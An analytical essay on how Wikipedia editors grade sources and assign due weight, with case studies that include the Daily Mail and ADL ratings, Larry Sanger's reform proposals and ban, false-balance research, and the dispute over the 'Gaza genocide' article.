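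The dispute over the *Daily Mail*, five years later, went much as Tkacz would have predicted. Still, people who disagree about immigration may be able to agree that the *Mail* invented a quote, because that is a claim about the newspaper. So it matters which truths editors have to settle before they can grade a source.

### Can editors grade a source without taking sides?

Defenders of Wikipedia's approach can say that editors judge a source by its procedures. Anyone can check whether a journal uses referees or a newspaper prints corrections, even if they dispute everything it has published. A homeopath and a pharmacologist, for example, could both confirm that Science-Based Medicine has an editorial board and written guidelines.

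But they would probably not agree that the board is "credible". Good procedures also do not guarantee accuracy. The *Journal of Internal Medicine* printed the legend about spinach, and the BBC published the wrong date for the Casio watch. The *Mail* also had editors and answered to a press regulator, but Wikipedia's editors rejected it because of what it had published.

Editors can instead look at a source's record on settled matters. If a newspaper has invented quotes from footballers, editors with different politics can agree that they have some reason to distrust its quotes from politicians. The archive.today case was similar, because people can compare a stored page with another copy. But this method assumes that a source is about as careful on disputed subjects as on settled ones. A newspaper may report football scores accurately and still distort climate change. Editors allow for this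 by grading some sources separately on different subjects, but the narrower and more contentious the subject, the fewer settled claims they have for checking the source.

In 2024, after a two-month discussion among 120 editors, Wikipedia's editors graded the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but kept it as generally reliable on hate groups and extremism in the United States. The ADL is an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and publishes counts of antisemitic incidents. One of the editors' reasons was that it had changed its method to classify pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents. Whether this is an error depends on what counts as antisemitism, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. More than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the decision.

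The editor who assessed the consensus also pointed to misinformation that the ADL had not retracted, which outsiders can check. If the editors had relied only on such errors, they could have claimed not to have taken a side. But they also faulted the ADL for how it classified protests, and in doing so they in effect rejected one side's definition.

In September 2021 an editor on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard was more direct. The editor supported a proposal to deprecate *The Daily Wire*, a conservative website, partly because the site "pushes views contrary to many facts of great importance". Someone who says this is relying on their own knowledge of the facts, which contradicts the argument's first premise that editors don't do so.

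Another defence is that editors grade a source before a particular dispute begins. An editor who wants to cite the *Mail* today for a flattering claim about a politician has to accept a decision others made in 2017, when nobody knew which claims it would affect. This makes it harder to choose sources according to the answer one wants. It protects most individual sentences, but is less effective in large controversies, because a source gets onto the list only after repeated arguments about it. Editors can also reopen a decision. They considered Fox News generally reliable in 2010, stopped doing so for politics and science in 2020, and by June 2024 graded it generally unreliable on those subjects. Their reasons in 2020 included its coverage of COVID-19 and climate change, which were political controversies at the time.

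Finally, defenders can say that people agree about reliability more easily than about the claims themselves. Only 880 domains have needed a place on the list, which is some evidence for this, although nobody may have looked closely at many of the others. Agreement about news outlets seems much weaker. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) compared the perennial sources list with an outside index of unreliable news sites and found that the two corresponded "only loosely". The index draws on ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. In the ratings that Yang and Colavizza used, that service put both *The Guardian* and Fox News in its "mixed" category, whereas Wikipedia's editors consider *The Guardian* generally reliable.

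### Do the accepted sources lean to one side?

Yang and Colavizza measured the political lean of the news sources that English Wikipedia cites. They took 29.3 million citations from May 2020 and looked up the cited domains in Media Bias Monitor, a database that estimates an outlet's lean from its Facebook followers. Facebook sorted users into five political groups, and the database assigns each group a value:

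score = (−2 × very liberal) + (−1 × liberal) + (0 × moderate) + (1 × conservative) + (2 × very conservative)

Each group name stands for that group's share of the outlet's followers. Suppose an outlet's followers are 20 percent very liberal, 40 percent liberal, 20 percent moderate, 15 percent conservative and 5 percent very conservative. Its score is −0.4 − 0.4 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.1, or −0.55.

The average citation scored −0.51, and most scored between −1 and 0. Yang and Colavizza call this a "moderate yet systematic" liberal lean. The lean appeared in every broad subject area, though sports articles cited somewhat more conservative outlets, and articles connected with politics or India cited somewhat more liberal ones.

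They then tested whether editors cited liberal outlets because they were looking for reliable ones. About 3 million of the citations also had a reliability rating from Media Bias/Fact Check. Sources did not become steadily more liberal as their ratings rose, as they should have if reliability explained the lean. Compared with "mostly factual" sources, those rated "high" were 0.09 points more liberal, but those rated "very high" were 0.16 points more conservative. "Mixed" sources were 0.20 points more liberal, perhaps partly because the group included *The Guardian*, which editors cite very often. "Low" sources were 0.09 points more conservative, but this difference almost vanished without YouTube.

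This is useful evidence about which outlets editors cite, but it doesn't show that they prefer liberal ones. The test compares cited sources only with one another, not with the articles editors could have cited instead. If most of the detailed news reporting in English comes from outlets with liberal readers, editors who chose at random would also produce a negative average. The score describes an outlet's readers rather than its articles, and zero is only the middle of the scale, so an outlet that scores zero isn't necessarily neutral. The researchers could score only 16.6 percent of the citations. Johnson and colleagues rightly call this a "small, non-representative fraction" of the sources in use, though most of them work for the Wikimedia Foundation and have an interest in defending Wikipedia.

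Critics of Wikipedia often treat a political lean in its source ratings as proof that editors judge outlets by their politics. The Media Research Center, an American conservative group, described the perennial sources list in 2025 as a blacklist biased against conservative outlets. The ratings do not fit a simple political test. Editors consider *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Daily Telegraph* generally reliable, and they have deprecated Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone on the left. They could still be quicker to condemn conservative outlets for the same faults. To find out, researchers would have to compare how editors treated outlets with different politics but similar records of error.

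A defender may answer that conservative outlets do worse because more of them are unreliable. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) compared the news sites that the political left and right linked to on Twitter, using reliability scores from NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets. In all six countries with scores (the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany, France and Italy), the right linked to sites with lower scores. If the scores are fair, even editors with no interest in politics would reject more of the right's favourite outlets. But someone who distrusts Wikipedia's editors may distrust NewsGuard's staff for the same reasons, and would need to see the specific errors behind the scores. The sites that people share on Twitter may also not represent conservative journalism as a whole.

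There is less evidence about geography. Yang and Colavizza mention an analysis of Wikipedia's citations from 2008, in which the BBC was the most cited news outlet, far ahead of *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. Four of the top twenty outlets were British, four were Australian and most of the others were American. These figures are old, but the English edition still prefers sources in English when they are as good as the alternatives. Yang and Colavizza add that the rules can shut out cultures that pass on knowledge by word of mouth, because there may be no published source to cite.

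An outlet can also be biased without printing anything false, through its choice of which stories to cover. Johnson and colleagues advise researchers to separate this bias, which begins in the newsroom, from bias in how Wikipedia's editors choose among outlets. Even if editors judged every newspaper's accuracy correctly, Wikipedia would still reflect the newspapers' choice of subjects. Editors also measure a view's prominence only among the sources they accept, so when they reject an outlet for its errors, they also leave its opinions out of that measurement.

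## How much space does each side of a dispute get?

Once editors have agreed which sources to accept, they still have to decide how much of an article each view in those sources should get. The neutrality policy sets this share, the view's due weight, in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. In practice, an editor goes through roughly these steps:

1. Gather the reliable sources on the article's subject.
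2. Sort them by the view they support.
3. Compare how prominent each view is among them.
4. Give the more prominent views more space and describe them in more detail.
5. Leave out any view that only a tiny minority holds, or cover it in a separate article.

An editor can give a view too much weight not only by spending too many words on it, but also by putting it near the top, illustrating it with a photograph, or setting it beside a well-established finding as if the two were rivals. Only published sources count towards a view's prominence, so a belief common among the public, or among Wikipedia's own editors, may get very little space if reliable sources seldom support it.

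In September 2003 Wales suggested a test on a Wikipedia mailing list, which the policy still paraphrases:

- If a majority holds a view, editors should easily find support for it in commonly accepted reference works.
- If a significant minority holds it, editors should easily be able to name prominent people who do.
- If only an extremely small minority holds it, it does not belong on Wikipedia, except perhaps in a side article. This applies even if the view is true and an editor can prove it.

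The policy gives present-day believers in a flat Earth as an example of a tiny minority. Wikipedia's article on the Earth does not mention them directly. An article about the flat Earth may describe the idea and its history at length, but it must make the modern scientific position clear.

Wales's test saves editors from counting sources, because a good textbook usually explains what most of a field thinks. But it doesn't specify how large a minority must be to count as significant, and "prominent" can mean different things. A film star who believed the Earth was flat would be a prominent supporter of the idea, but their opinion wouldn't matter to geologists. Editors therefore need to know whose opinions to consider before they can apply the test.

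### An illustration with 40 sources

Wikipedia has no formula for dividing space between views, and the following example is only an illustration. Suppose historians disagree about how a medieval king died. View A is that someone poisoned him, view B is that he died of a disease, and view C is that he escaped and died abroad. Editors have found 40 reliable sources. Twelve are by specialists in the king's reign, and of these, five support A, six support B and one supports C. The other 28 are general works, such as national histories and newspaper features, and of these, 25 support A, two support B and one supports C.

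| How editors count | A (poison) | B (disease) | C (escape) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 sources equally | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| The 12 specialists only | 42% | 50% | 8% |
| Each specialist ten times, each general source once | 51% | 42% | 7% |

If all the sources count equally, A leads 30 to 8. Among the specialists alone, B leads 6 to 5. If each specialist counts as much as ten general sources, A leads with 5 × 10 + 25 = 75 points to B's 6 × 10 + 2 = 62. B overtakes A only when a specialist counts for more than 23 general sources.

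Two editors could agree on what each of these sources says and still disagree about which view is the majority, because they count different sources. In a 600-word section, an editor who counted all the sources equally would give 450 words to poison and 120 to disease, while one who counted only specialists would give 250 to poison and 300 to disease.

There are good reasons to favour specialists. They have probably studied the original documents, whereas generalists may have copied one another, as writers did with the estimate of how much of the Earth lichens cover. All 25 general sources for poison could go back to one old textbook.

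But specialists are not always the best judges of their own subject. Most specialists in astrology practise it, so if editors counted only their views, the majority view would be that astrology works. Editors avoid this by relying on astronomers and psychologists, but they must first decide which fields are competent to judge astrology.

### Two ideas of neutrality

The longer early version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy asked editors to "write for the enemy" so that both sides could accept an article, as Wales had wanted in 2001. Editors were to find the best published arguments against their own position and present them as sympathetically as they could. The tone should suggest that every position was at least plausible, and the article should not declare a winner. Under this idea of neutrality, an editor can test a description of a view by showing it to people who hold it.

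The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, describes the encyclopedia's current aim as a "faithful and proportional summary" of what the best available sources say. Editors check such a summary against the published literature, and the people in the dispute don't have to accept it. A creationist, for example, may reject an article on evolution that accurately reflects biologists' work.

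The older idea of writing a description both sides can accept is hard to apply when one side rejects every fair draft. Giving each side space in proportion to its coverage in reliable sources avoids this problem, but a group gets little space if editors have already judged its favourite publications unreliable.

The two ideas were never completely separate. The early policy already advised against giving a small minority's view as much attention as a very popular one. Editors were to represent views in proportion to their support "among experts on the subject, or among the concerned parties". These groups can disagree widely. On the history of a religion, for example, the experts may be secular historians and the concerned parties may be believers. The present rule mostly favours the experts, since they write most of the sources that editors consider best on academic subjects.

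### Sanger's argument for the older idea

Sanger was Wikipedia's paid "chief organizer" until early 2002 and wrote some of its first rules. He has criticised the project for most of the time since, at first for hostility to experts and more recently for a liberal bias (Smallbones, 2026, *Is Larry Sanger the co-founder of Wikipedia?*). In September 2025 he published nine proposals for reform, which run to about 37,000 words (HaeB and Bri, 2025, *Larry Sanger returns with "Nine Theses on Wikipedia"; WMF publishes transparency report*). Four of the proposals concern neutrality.

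In *Nine Theses*, Sanger argues that an article can be neutral only among some range of views, because nobody can include every crank. An encyclopedia of American politics may take a right to own guns for granted, but a British one that did so would be biased. Wikipedia limits its range to "significant" views in "reliable" sources, but people with different worldviews disagree about which views and sources those are. Editors who choose the sources first and then aim for neutrality among them have already taken a side. Sanger thinks Wikipedia's editors have sided with the Western establishment, whose outlook he calls "globalist, academic, secular, and progressive".

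One of his examples is the article "Yahweh", which describes Yahweh as an ancient Semitic god of weather and war. Sanger replies that this is the view of secular professors of religion, and that the article ignores religious Bible scholars who disagree. The example of the 40 sources has the same difficulty, since editors could count historians of the ancient Near East, all Bible scholars, or the people who worship Yahweh.

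He proposes equal space for competing views as the best general rule, and would not remove even extreme minority positions entirely. Articles could still report which view most scientists hold. When there are many opinions, he accepts dividing space by the number of supporters, but only as an "imperfect solution". Alternatively, Wikipedia could publish several articles on the same subject, each written within a stated framework. He also wants editors to abandon the perennial sources list and accept a much wider range of publications.

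Sanger is right that the choice of sources comes before measuring balance. But giving each view equal space does not remove that choice, because somebody still has to decide what counts as a separate view. In the example of the king, each view would get a third of the section, so the story of his escape would rise from 5 percent to 33 percent. If the people who believe he was poisoned then split over whether to blame the queen or a bishop, they could ask for two shares.

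The early policy that Sanger wants to revive supports him less than he suggests. It forbade articles to imply that one side was correct, but it also called for proportionate coverage and stated that neutrality did not require editors to "give equal validity" to repugnant views. Sanger now calls the early hopes for agreement "foolishly idealistic", because some people refused to let their opponents have a fair say. He writes that this became obvious in Wikipedia's first year.

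Several editors replied in the comments on HaeB and Bri's report. StefenTower thought that an encyclopedia should reflect the prevailing view of its time, and that covering minority positions extensively in case they gain support later would be guessing about the future. He accepted that Wikipedia could perhaps present other perspectives better. He also saw a bias that Sanger had not mentioned, towards the interests of the corporations that own much of the media.

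Another editor, Gotitbro, pointed out that Wikipedia already has separate articles on Catholic, Islamic, Jewish and Hindu views of evolution. In his opinion, editors cannot treat those views as equal to the scientific literature in the main article on a scientific subject. This only partly answers the proposal for competing articles, because Wikipedia's article on Islamic views of evolution describes those views from outside, whereas Sanger wants to let people write from within a framework.

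HaeB made the more practical objection that Sanger, in his long explanations of the theses, draws no lessons from Citizendium, the online encyclopedia he started in 2006. Citizendium, which required contributors to use their real names and later adopted a charter for governing itself, tried several of the changes he now recommends.

Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia since its first year, defends due weight in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026). In her experience, when someone disputes a passage, the policy makes editors look for more and better sources, which improves the article. An equal-space rule would give them less reason to search, since extra sources would not get a view more space. Her argument is less likely to persuade people who think editors have excluded their preferred sources.

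### Two accounts of Sanger's ban

On June 19, 2026, Sanger asked editors to approve a "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity", a group that would work for several of these reforms. Three days later, editors banned him from Wikipedia indefinitely for "canvassing", which means inviting people to a discussion to sway its outcome.

On June 19, the day he submitted the proposal, Larry Sanger told his 91,000 followers on X that Wikipedians were debating his project and linked to the discussion. When someone asked whether they could still join, he replied that "the playground moms who rule Wikipedia" might block him if he answered, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*. Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator, told the outlet that they had warned him about similar behaviour two months earlier.

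Bri, Smallbones and colleagues (2026), in *An exclusive club*, quote the closing statement, which found a "clear consensus" for the ban and "general agreement" that Sanger had canvassed and was not there to build the encyclopedia. Many editors were also concerned that he was calling for "outing", or revealing other editors' identities. Some had proposed narrower restrictions, such as barring him from certain topics, but these did not win enough support. An administrator first imposed the ban before the required 72 hours of discussion had passed. Someone then lifted it, and a second administrator reimposed it after the 72 hours were over.

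Sanger gives a different account in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’* (Bandler, 2026). He told Bandler that a "mob" had banned him for trying to bring a more diverse group of thinkers to the site. He said he had not asked his followers to take his side or even join the discussion, and that no rule forbids mentioning a discussion on social media. He called the outing charge a "harmful lie". He wants Wikipedia's most senior officials to give their real names, but says he opposes exposing anyone who relies on anonymity.

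The charge of canvassing has some support. Sanger's post did not ask for votes, but many of his followers presumably shared his low opinion of Wikipedia, so he could expect those who turned up to favour his project. The outing charge is weaker, since he proposed a new rule that would apply to people in senior positions. At least one editor, Randy Kryn, thought a reprimand and a short ban for canvassing would have been enough.

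The ban has no bearing on whether Sanger is right about neutrality. Gustafson notes that proposing the project was not an offence in itself. But editors settle due weight through discussion, so an influx of editors from one side could change which sources count in an article. Editors therefore have a reason to restrict canvassing even when they disagree about the proposal behind it.

### Does giving each side a spokesman mislead readers?

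False balance means presenting two views as equally supported when they are not. Wikipedia's neutrality policy gives the example of a sentence saying that Simon Wiesenthal describes the Holocaust as a program to exterminate the Jewish people and that David Irving disputes this. The sentence may report both men correctly, but by naming one person on each side, it hides that almost everyone who has studied the subject agrees with Wiesenthal.

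Sanger wants to remove the term "false balance" from the policy. He argues that anyone who calls a balance between A and B "false" is declaring that one of them is true. This does not follow, because if 38 of 40 sources support A, an editor can see that a half-and-half summary misrepresents the sources without knowing whether A is true. His better objection is that people who use the term ignore how common each view is in the general population. A summary that misrepresents the balance of opinion among experts may be accurate for the public, so calling a balance false makes sense only if the group is specified.

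An obvious remedy is to quote both sides and state how many experts support each. *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested whether this works. One experiment used the real answers of a panel of American economists to four statements. The economists largely agreed on two of them. For instance, 93 percent thought a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 percent disagreed. They were divided on the other two. For example, 38 percent agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36 percent disagreed.

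Each of the 393 participants in the final sample saw one statement and the exact percentages. Some also read a short comment from an economist who agreed and another from one who did not. Koehler then asked everyone how much the experts agreed, how likely two randomly picked experts were to share an opinion, and how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement.

When most economists accepted a statement, participants who had read the two comments thought there was less agreement than participants who had seen only the percentages did. Those who had read the comments were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough on these statements to guide government policy. The comments made little difference to how much agreement participants saw on the statements that divided economists.

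The effect was clear when Koehler combined the three questions about agreement, but not for the question about 20 further economists alone. That question was the closest to repeating the percentages. Participants may have remembered the numbers reasonably well and still felt that the experts were more divided.

Koehler's other experiments used film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had given a film positive, mixed or negative reviews, and estimated its overall score out of 100. Some also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews. In the first experiment, those who read the excerpts gave the well-reviewed films an average of 88.4, compared with 90.0 for those who saw only the counts. In the third, those who read the excerpts had to rate each one before estimating the film's score, and the averages were 84.0 and 88.9. The difference may have grown because people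 paid more attention to the excerpts. If so, the effect could be stronger in ordinary news reports, where a vivid quotation is likely to attract more attention than a percentage.

These effects are modest, and the participants were Americans doing a short online task for 25 cents. They probably had no strong feelings about unnamed films or taxi prices. Earlier research that Koehler reviews had mixed results. In one study of news articles, adding a comment from a dissenting expert had no reliable effect.

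Imundo (2021) reports three later experiments on climate change, where many people already have firm opinions. Reading a view that contradicted the scientific consensus lowered people's estimates of how far experts agree, even when the consensus view appeared beside it. This happened whether or not the dissenter was an expert. Reading a statement about the weight of the evidence afterwards helped counteract the effect. The experiments support Koehler's general finding on a more controversial subject, but they don't repeat his exactly, because his participants had the precise numbers in front of them.

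This creates a problem with Wales's test, which requires Wikipedia's editors to name prominent people who hold a minority view. An editor who then names one person on the majority side has reproduced Koehler's two comments. Adding the percentages will help, but some readers will probably still overestimate the disagreement. Koehler suggests testing whether people judge better when they see several comments, in proportion to the number of experts on each side. An editor could similarly cite several historians for the majority view and one for the minority.

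The order of the comments may matter too. Participants in the economics experiment rated, on a five-point scale, whether the experts agreed enough to guide policy. The average was 3.25 when the supporting economist's comment came first and 2.87 when the opponent's did. The order had no clear effect on how much agreement participants saw, so this result could be a fluke. If it is real, two articles with the same sources and the same word count for each side could leave readers with different impressions.

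## When does an article state a disputed claim as fact?

An article can describe every side of a dispute and still open by stating one side's conclusion as fact. Editors call this writing in "Wikipedia's voice". The alternative is in-text attribution, naming in the sentence who holds the view, as in "Smith argues that the king was poisoned".

The neutrality policy has three rules for choosing between the two:

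- Editors should not state opinions as facts. For example, they should not write that genocide is evil, but they may report that a named person called it the epitome of human evil.
- Editors should not state seriously contested claims as facts. If reliable sources contradict each other, editors should treat what the sources say as opinions.
- Editors should not state uncontested facts as opinions. They should write that the sky is blue, not that a certain author believes it is.

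Because of the third rule, editors can't safely attribute every claim to the people who make it. "Astronomers say that the Earth orbits the Sun" is accurate, but it suggests that some competent people disagree. Editors therefore have to decide whether a claim is seriously contested before they write the sentence, and they break a rule if they misjudge it either way.

The first rule mostly depends on the same decision, since the early policy defined an opinion as a claim in serious dispute. The genocide example is an exception. Hardly anyone denies that genocide is evil, but editors must still attribute the statement because it is a value judgement.

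The policy leaves editors to decide how much disagreement is "serious" and whose disagreement counts. Read literally, the second rule would turn a fact into an opinion as soon as one reliable source denied it, but editors are also supposed to ignore tiny minorities. Most editors would state a claim plainly if 39 of 40 sources agreed, and attribute it if only 20 did.

Wikipedia comes closest to giving a verdict when an article states a claim as fact. Editors can say they have judged only whether serious sources dispute the claim, not whether it is true. But when they conclude that none do, readers see the same sentence they would see if the editors had investigated the claim and found it true.

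### From "allegations of genocide" to "Gaza genocide"

According to an unfinished draft for The Signpost, an editor created an article called "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza" on December 29, 2023. Editors renamed it "Gaza genocide" in July 2024, after about two months of debate.

Supporters of the new title argued that scholars largely agreed. Ynet's *Amid Gaza war, Wikipedia editors conclude Israel guilty of genocide* reports that they cited the *Journal of Genocide Research*, a Holocaust historian and a professor of human rights. They also cited a Brookings Institution survey of Middle East scholars, in which a third called Israel's actions genocide and 41 percent called them "major war crimes akin to genocide". Opponents said that enough scholars rejected the charge to rule out the title, and that Wikipedia still had an article called "Allegations of genocide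 in the 2023 Hamas attack on Israel".

The survey supports the new title less than it may seem to. About three quarters of the scholars chose either "genocide" or "akin to genocide", but those who chose "akin to genocide" could have chosen "genocide". The respondents were also specialists in the region, who may know little about how lawyers or genocide scholars define the crime.

Some supporters made an argument that did not depend on agreement among scholars. According to Jewish Journal, they pointed out that Wikipedia has an article called "Extraterrestrial life", although nobody has found any. The naming rules also allow a judgemental name if most sources use it, such as "Boston Massacre". An editor could therefore accept "Gaza genocide" as the usual name for the subject without accepting that a genocide had taken place. Joe Roe, the editor who closed the discussion, found a loose consensus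 for the change.

In a request for comment on adding Gaza to Wikipedia's list of genocides, opponents argued that the charge was too widely disputed to state as fact in Wikipedia's voice, especially before the International Court of Justice had ruled. Stuart Marshall closed the discussion in September 2024 and found a consensus for inclusion. Jewish Journal quotes him as writing that it was "not close" and that he had "discarded the argument that scholars haven't reached a conclusion". By discarding that argument, he in effect decided that the scholarly disagreement was not serious enough to keep Gaza off the list.

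Neither discussion settled how the article on Gaza should begin. The Signpost draft records two failed proposals to delete the article and four more to rename it, but no separate decision about the first sentence. By November 2025 that sentence defined the genocide as the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" in Gaza by Israel. It asserted that Israel intended the destruction, whereas a title might only name a subject.

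### Wales's criticism and the editors' replies

Jimmy Wales objected to the article on its talk page on November 2, 2025, after a CNN interviewer had asked him about it. In the interview, which aired the next day, he called it "one of the worst Wikipedia entries I've seen in a very long time". Some news outlets reported that he had locked the page. *Jimbo's book, an argument about genocide, and a train of shame* (Bri, Oltrepier and Smallbones, 2025) corrected this, explaining that another user, ScottishFinnishRadish, had locked it on October 28 and that Wales no longer had an administrator's powers.

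Writing in a personal capacity, Wales argued that the article stated a "highly contested" claim in Wikipedia's voice, and that the neutrality policy therefore required an immediate correction. He proposed an opening saying that multiple governments, NGOs and legal bodies had "described or rejected" the characterisation of Israel's actions as genocide. He also wanted editors to separate reports of conduct and casualties from the legal question.

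An editor called Bluethricecreamman replied that "dozens of hours of discussion and RfCs galore" (requests for comment) had gone into the text. Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?* (2025) quotes several others. Hemiauchenia asked why the views of "the largely impartial UN and human rights scholars" should count the same as the "obviously partisan opinions of commentators and governments". Wales answered that neutrality required this, and that editors should document the debate without taking sides. Cortador objected that Wikipedia had never treated all voices as equal, since otherwise its article on the Earth would describe the planet's shape as "under debate". Darouet accused Wales of giving in to political pressure and asking editors to "betray scholarship".

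Wilmot (2026) reports in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* that another editor remarked that Wales was "just an editor". Wales had quoted the policy, which says that editors cannot override neutrality by consensus. His opponents also accepted the policy, but they thought the article complied with it. Only the editors could decide whether it did, and they decide by consensus.

### The case for each wording

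By the time Wales intervened, the editors who preferred a plain statement had stronger evidence than in 2024. In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide, and the International Association of Genocide Scholars, which has about 500 members, passed a resolution with the same conclusion. In a December letter from advocacy groups, CAIR (2025), an American Muslim civil rights organisation, accused Wales and Sanger of ignoring a "broad consensus" among scholars, human rights organisations and UN experts.

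If these are the best sources, a government's denial should not outweigh them. Israel's foreign ministry called the UN findings "fake", but a government accused of a crime has an obvious reason to deny the charge. If its denial were enough to make the charge "seriously contested", Wikipedia could hardly ever state as fact that a government had committed an atrocity.

Israel's denial is one reason to attribute the claim of genocide rather than state it as fact. Another is that the 1948 Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, and people who agree about how many civilians died can still disagree about intent. According to the Signpost draft, Ehud Olmert, a former Israeli prime minister, saw evidence of war crimes but did not consider them genocide. South Africa's case against Israel at the International Court of Justice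 will probably last until at least 2029.

In December 2025, Wales added that no major news organisation, including Reuters and the BBC, used the word "genocide" in its own voice to describe Gaza (GZERO Media, 2025). This is relevant because editors consider such outlets reliable. However, editors usually prefer scholarship to news on academic subjects, and a news agency may avoid a word out of caution rather than because its reporters doubt that it applies.

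In the same interview, Wales said that taking a side would require "nearly unanimity within the community". If he meant Wikipedia's community, his test differs from the policy's, which measures a view's prominence in reliable sources, not among editors. His test would also let a small group of determined editors prevent a plain statement about almost anything.

Cortador's comparison with the shape of the Earth also goes too far. No reputable geologist thinks the Earth is flat, whereas the Gaza article itself says that some academics and countries reject the charge of genocide. It also calls the scholarly consensus "increasing", which implies that some scholars had yet to be persuaded.

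But Wales's proposed opening did not tell readers who had described the war as genocide, who had rejected the description, or how many were on each side, so it risked creating a false balance. Editors could avoid this and still use attribution by writing that a UN commission, the main association of genocide scholars and several human rights groups have found that Israel committed genocide, and that Israel, some other governments and some scholars reject the finding. This would answer Hemiauchenia's complaint about equal weight. Editors who think the matter is settled would still object, under the third rule, that it presents a fact as an opinion.

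The policy made both sides argue from published sources and required the article to report Israel's denial, which it does. But it did not determine whether editors should wait for a court, whether they should apply the legal definition or the broader ones some scholars use, or how many dissenting scholars make a dispute serious. As of November 2026, the article still opened with the definition Wales had criticised.

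The policy's three rules also do not prevent every dispute about an article's first sentence. In February 2026 an editor added that the October 7 attackers came from the "blockaded" Gaza Strip. A supporter of the word opened a formal discussion in September, which was still going on when The Jewish Press published *Outrage Over First Line of Wikipedia's Oct. 7 Entry* (2026). The supporter called the blockade necessary context, while an opponent thought that "the word suggests justification". An editor can accept that there was a blockade and still object to mentioning it there. That disagreement is about which facts belong in the sentence, so it is not resolved by choosing whether to state the blockade as fact or attribute it to a source.

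### The origin of COVID-19

Scientists who disagree about where COVID-19 came from are asking the same question. The virus either reached people from an animal in nature or escaped from a laboratory, and better evidence could show which. But Wikipedia editors still have to decide how seriously the answer is contested.

Silent Lunch's blog post *A Brief Example of the Problem With Wikipedia and LLMs* quotes Wikipedia's article as stating that the COVID-19 virus "most likely" reached humans through another animal, and that a laboratory leak is "speculation" and "not supported by evidence". Silent Lunch objects that agencies including the FBI and the US Department of Energy have judged a leak at least as likely, and that many well-qualified scientists take the possibility seriously. The post cites no survey to show how many.

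Here too, the answer depends partly on which sources editors count. Virologists are better placed to interpret the virus's genes, but an intelligence agency might know more about what happened in a particular laboratory. The first quoted statement is also more cautious than the opening of the Gaza article, because "most likely" lets editors favour one explanation in Wikipedia's voice without ruling out the other. "Not supported by evidence" is a much stronger claim, and harder to defend if the agencies had any evidence for their judgements.

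### What the Arbitration Committee did

The Arbitration Committee, which rules on editors' conduct but not on content, has repeatedly intervened in disputes over Israel and the Palestinians. In a January 2024 motion on Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard*, it found that one or more banned editors had been recruiting people to discussions, and asking others to make edits for them, to promote a pro-Israel point of view.

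In January 2025 the committee banned eight editors from the subject. Two were pro-Israel, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Topic Bans 8 Editors from Israel-Palestine Area* (2025), and other reports describe the remaining six as pro-Palestinian. Their misconduct included repeatedly undoing each other's changes, insulting people and misrepresenting sources, according to The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors*. The committee also created a penalty under which no more than a third of an editor's edits in any 30 days can be about the conflict (Bri, *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*, 2025).

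Accounts differ on whether the committee went further. Bri's summary lists a rule against describing violent engagements in the conflict with words such as "massacre" or "genocide", but Jewish Journal reported that a measure restricting such words in titles had failed. The Gaza article has kept "genocide" in its title and text, which fits Jewish Journal's account better.

In April 2025 the committee went on to ban two editors from the whole site for misconduct outside Wikipedia, after reviewing a 244-page dossier about a chat server run by Tech for Palestine, a pro-Palestinian coalition (Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025)). In January 2026 it voted 7 to 5 to ban Iskandar323 for repeatedly breaking an earlier topic ban, and that April it voted 12 to 0 to ban M.Bitton. In JNS's *Wikipedia banning two anti-Israel editors a ‘significant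 step,’ expert says*, Shlomit Lir, a researcher at the University of Haifa, said that many biased edits remained in the articles despite the bans.

### The Anti-Defamation League's reports

The ADL is a party to these disputes, so it has an interest in showing that Wikipedia's editors are biased. In June 2024, the editors graded it generally unreliable on the conflict. Nine months later it published *Editing for Hate*, which accused about 30 editors of coordinating to slant articles against Israel. It had also praised the January 2025 bans and publicly named most of the pro-Palestinian editors involved, according to JNS. But Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit, so others can check the ADL's counts.

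The historian Shira Klein criticized the 2025 report, which had cited her research. She said that the ADL had misrepresented her findings and used a faulty method. Her co-author, Jan Grabowski, disagreed.

A second report, ADL's *Damage Done* (2026), appeared in October 2026. It argues that banning editors left their work in place. Israel National News' *ADL* (2026) summarises its main findings:

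- Coordinated editing by the original group fell by about 95 percent after the first report.
- On six prominent articles, 91 percent of one banned editor's work was still in the text.
- Nineteen accounts, including 11 that the ADL had newly identified, were still slanting articles on the subject.
- Among 229 articles that at least two of these accounts had edited, the 11 newly identified ones had made the latest edit to about six in ten.

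These figures do not establish bias. Text may survive because nobody has checked it, as the ADL suggests, or because other editors checked it and found it accurate. To tell which, researchers would need to compare the banned editor's 91 percent with the figure for other editors of the same articles, and check the surviving passages against their sources. The figure for latest edits is even weaker evidence. Israel National News describes the latest edit as "effectively the page's current text", but the editor who made it may have changed only a comma.

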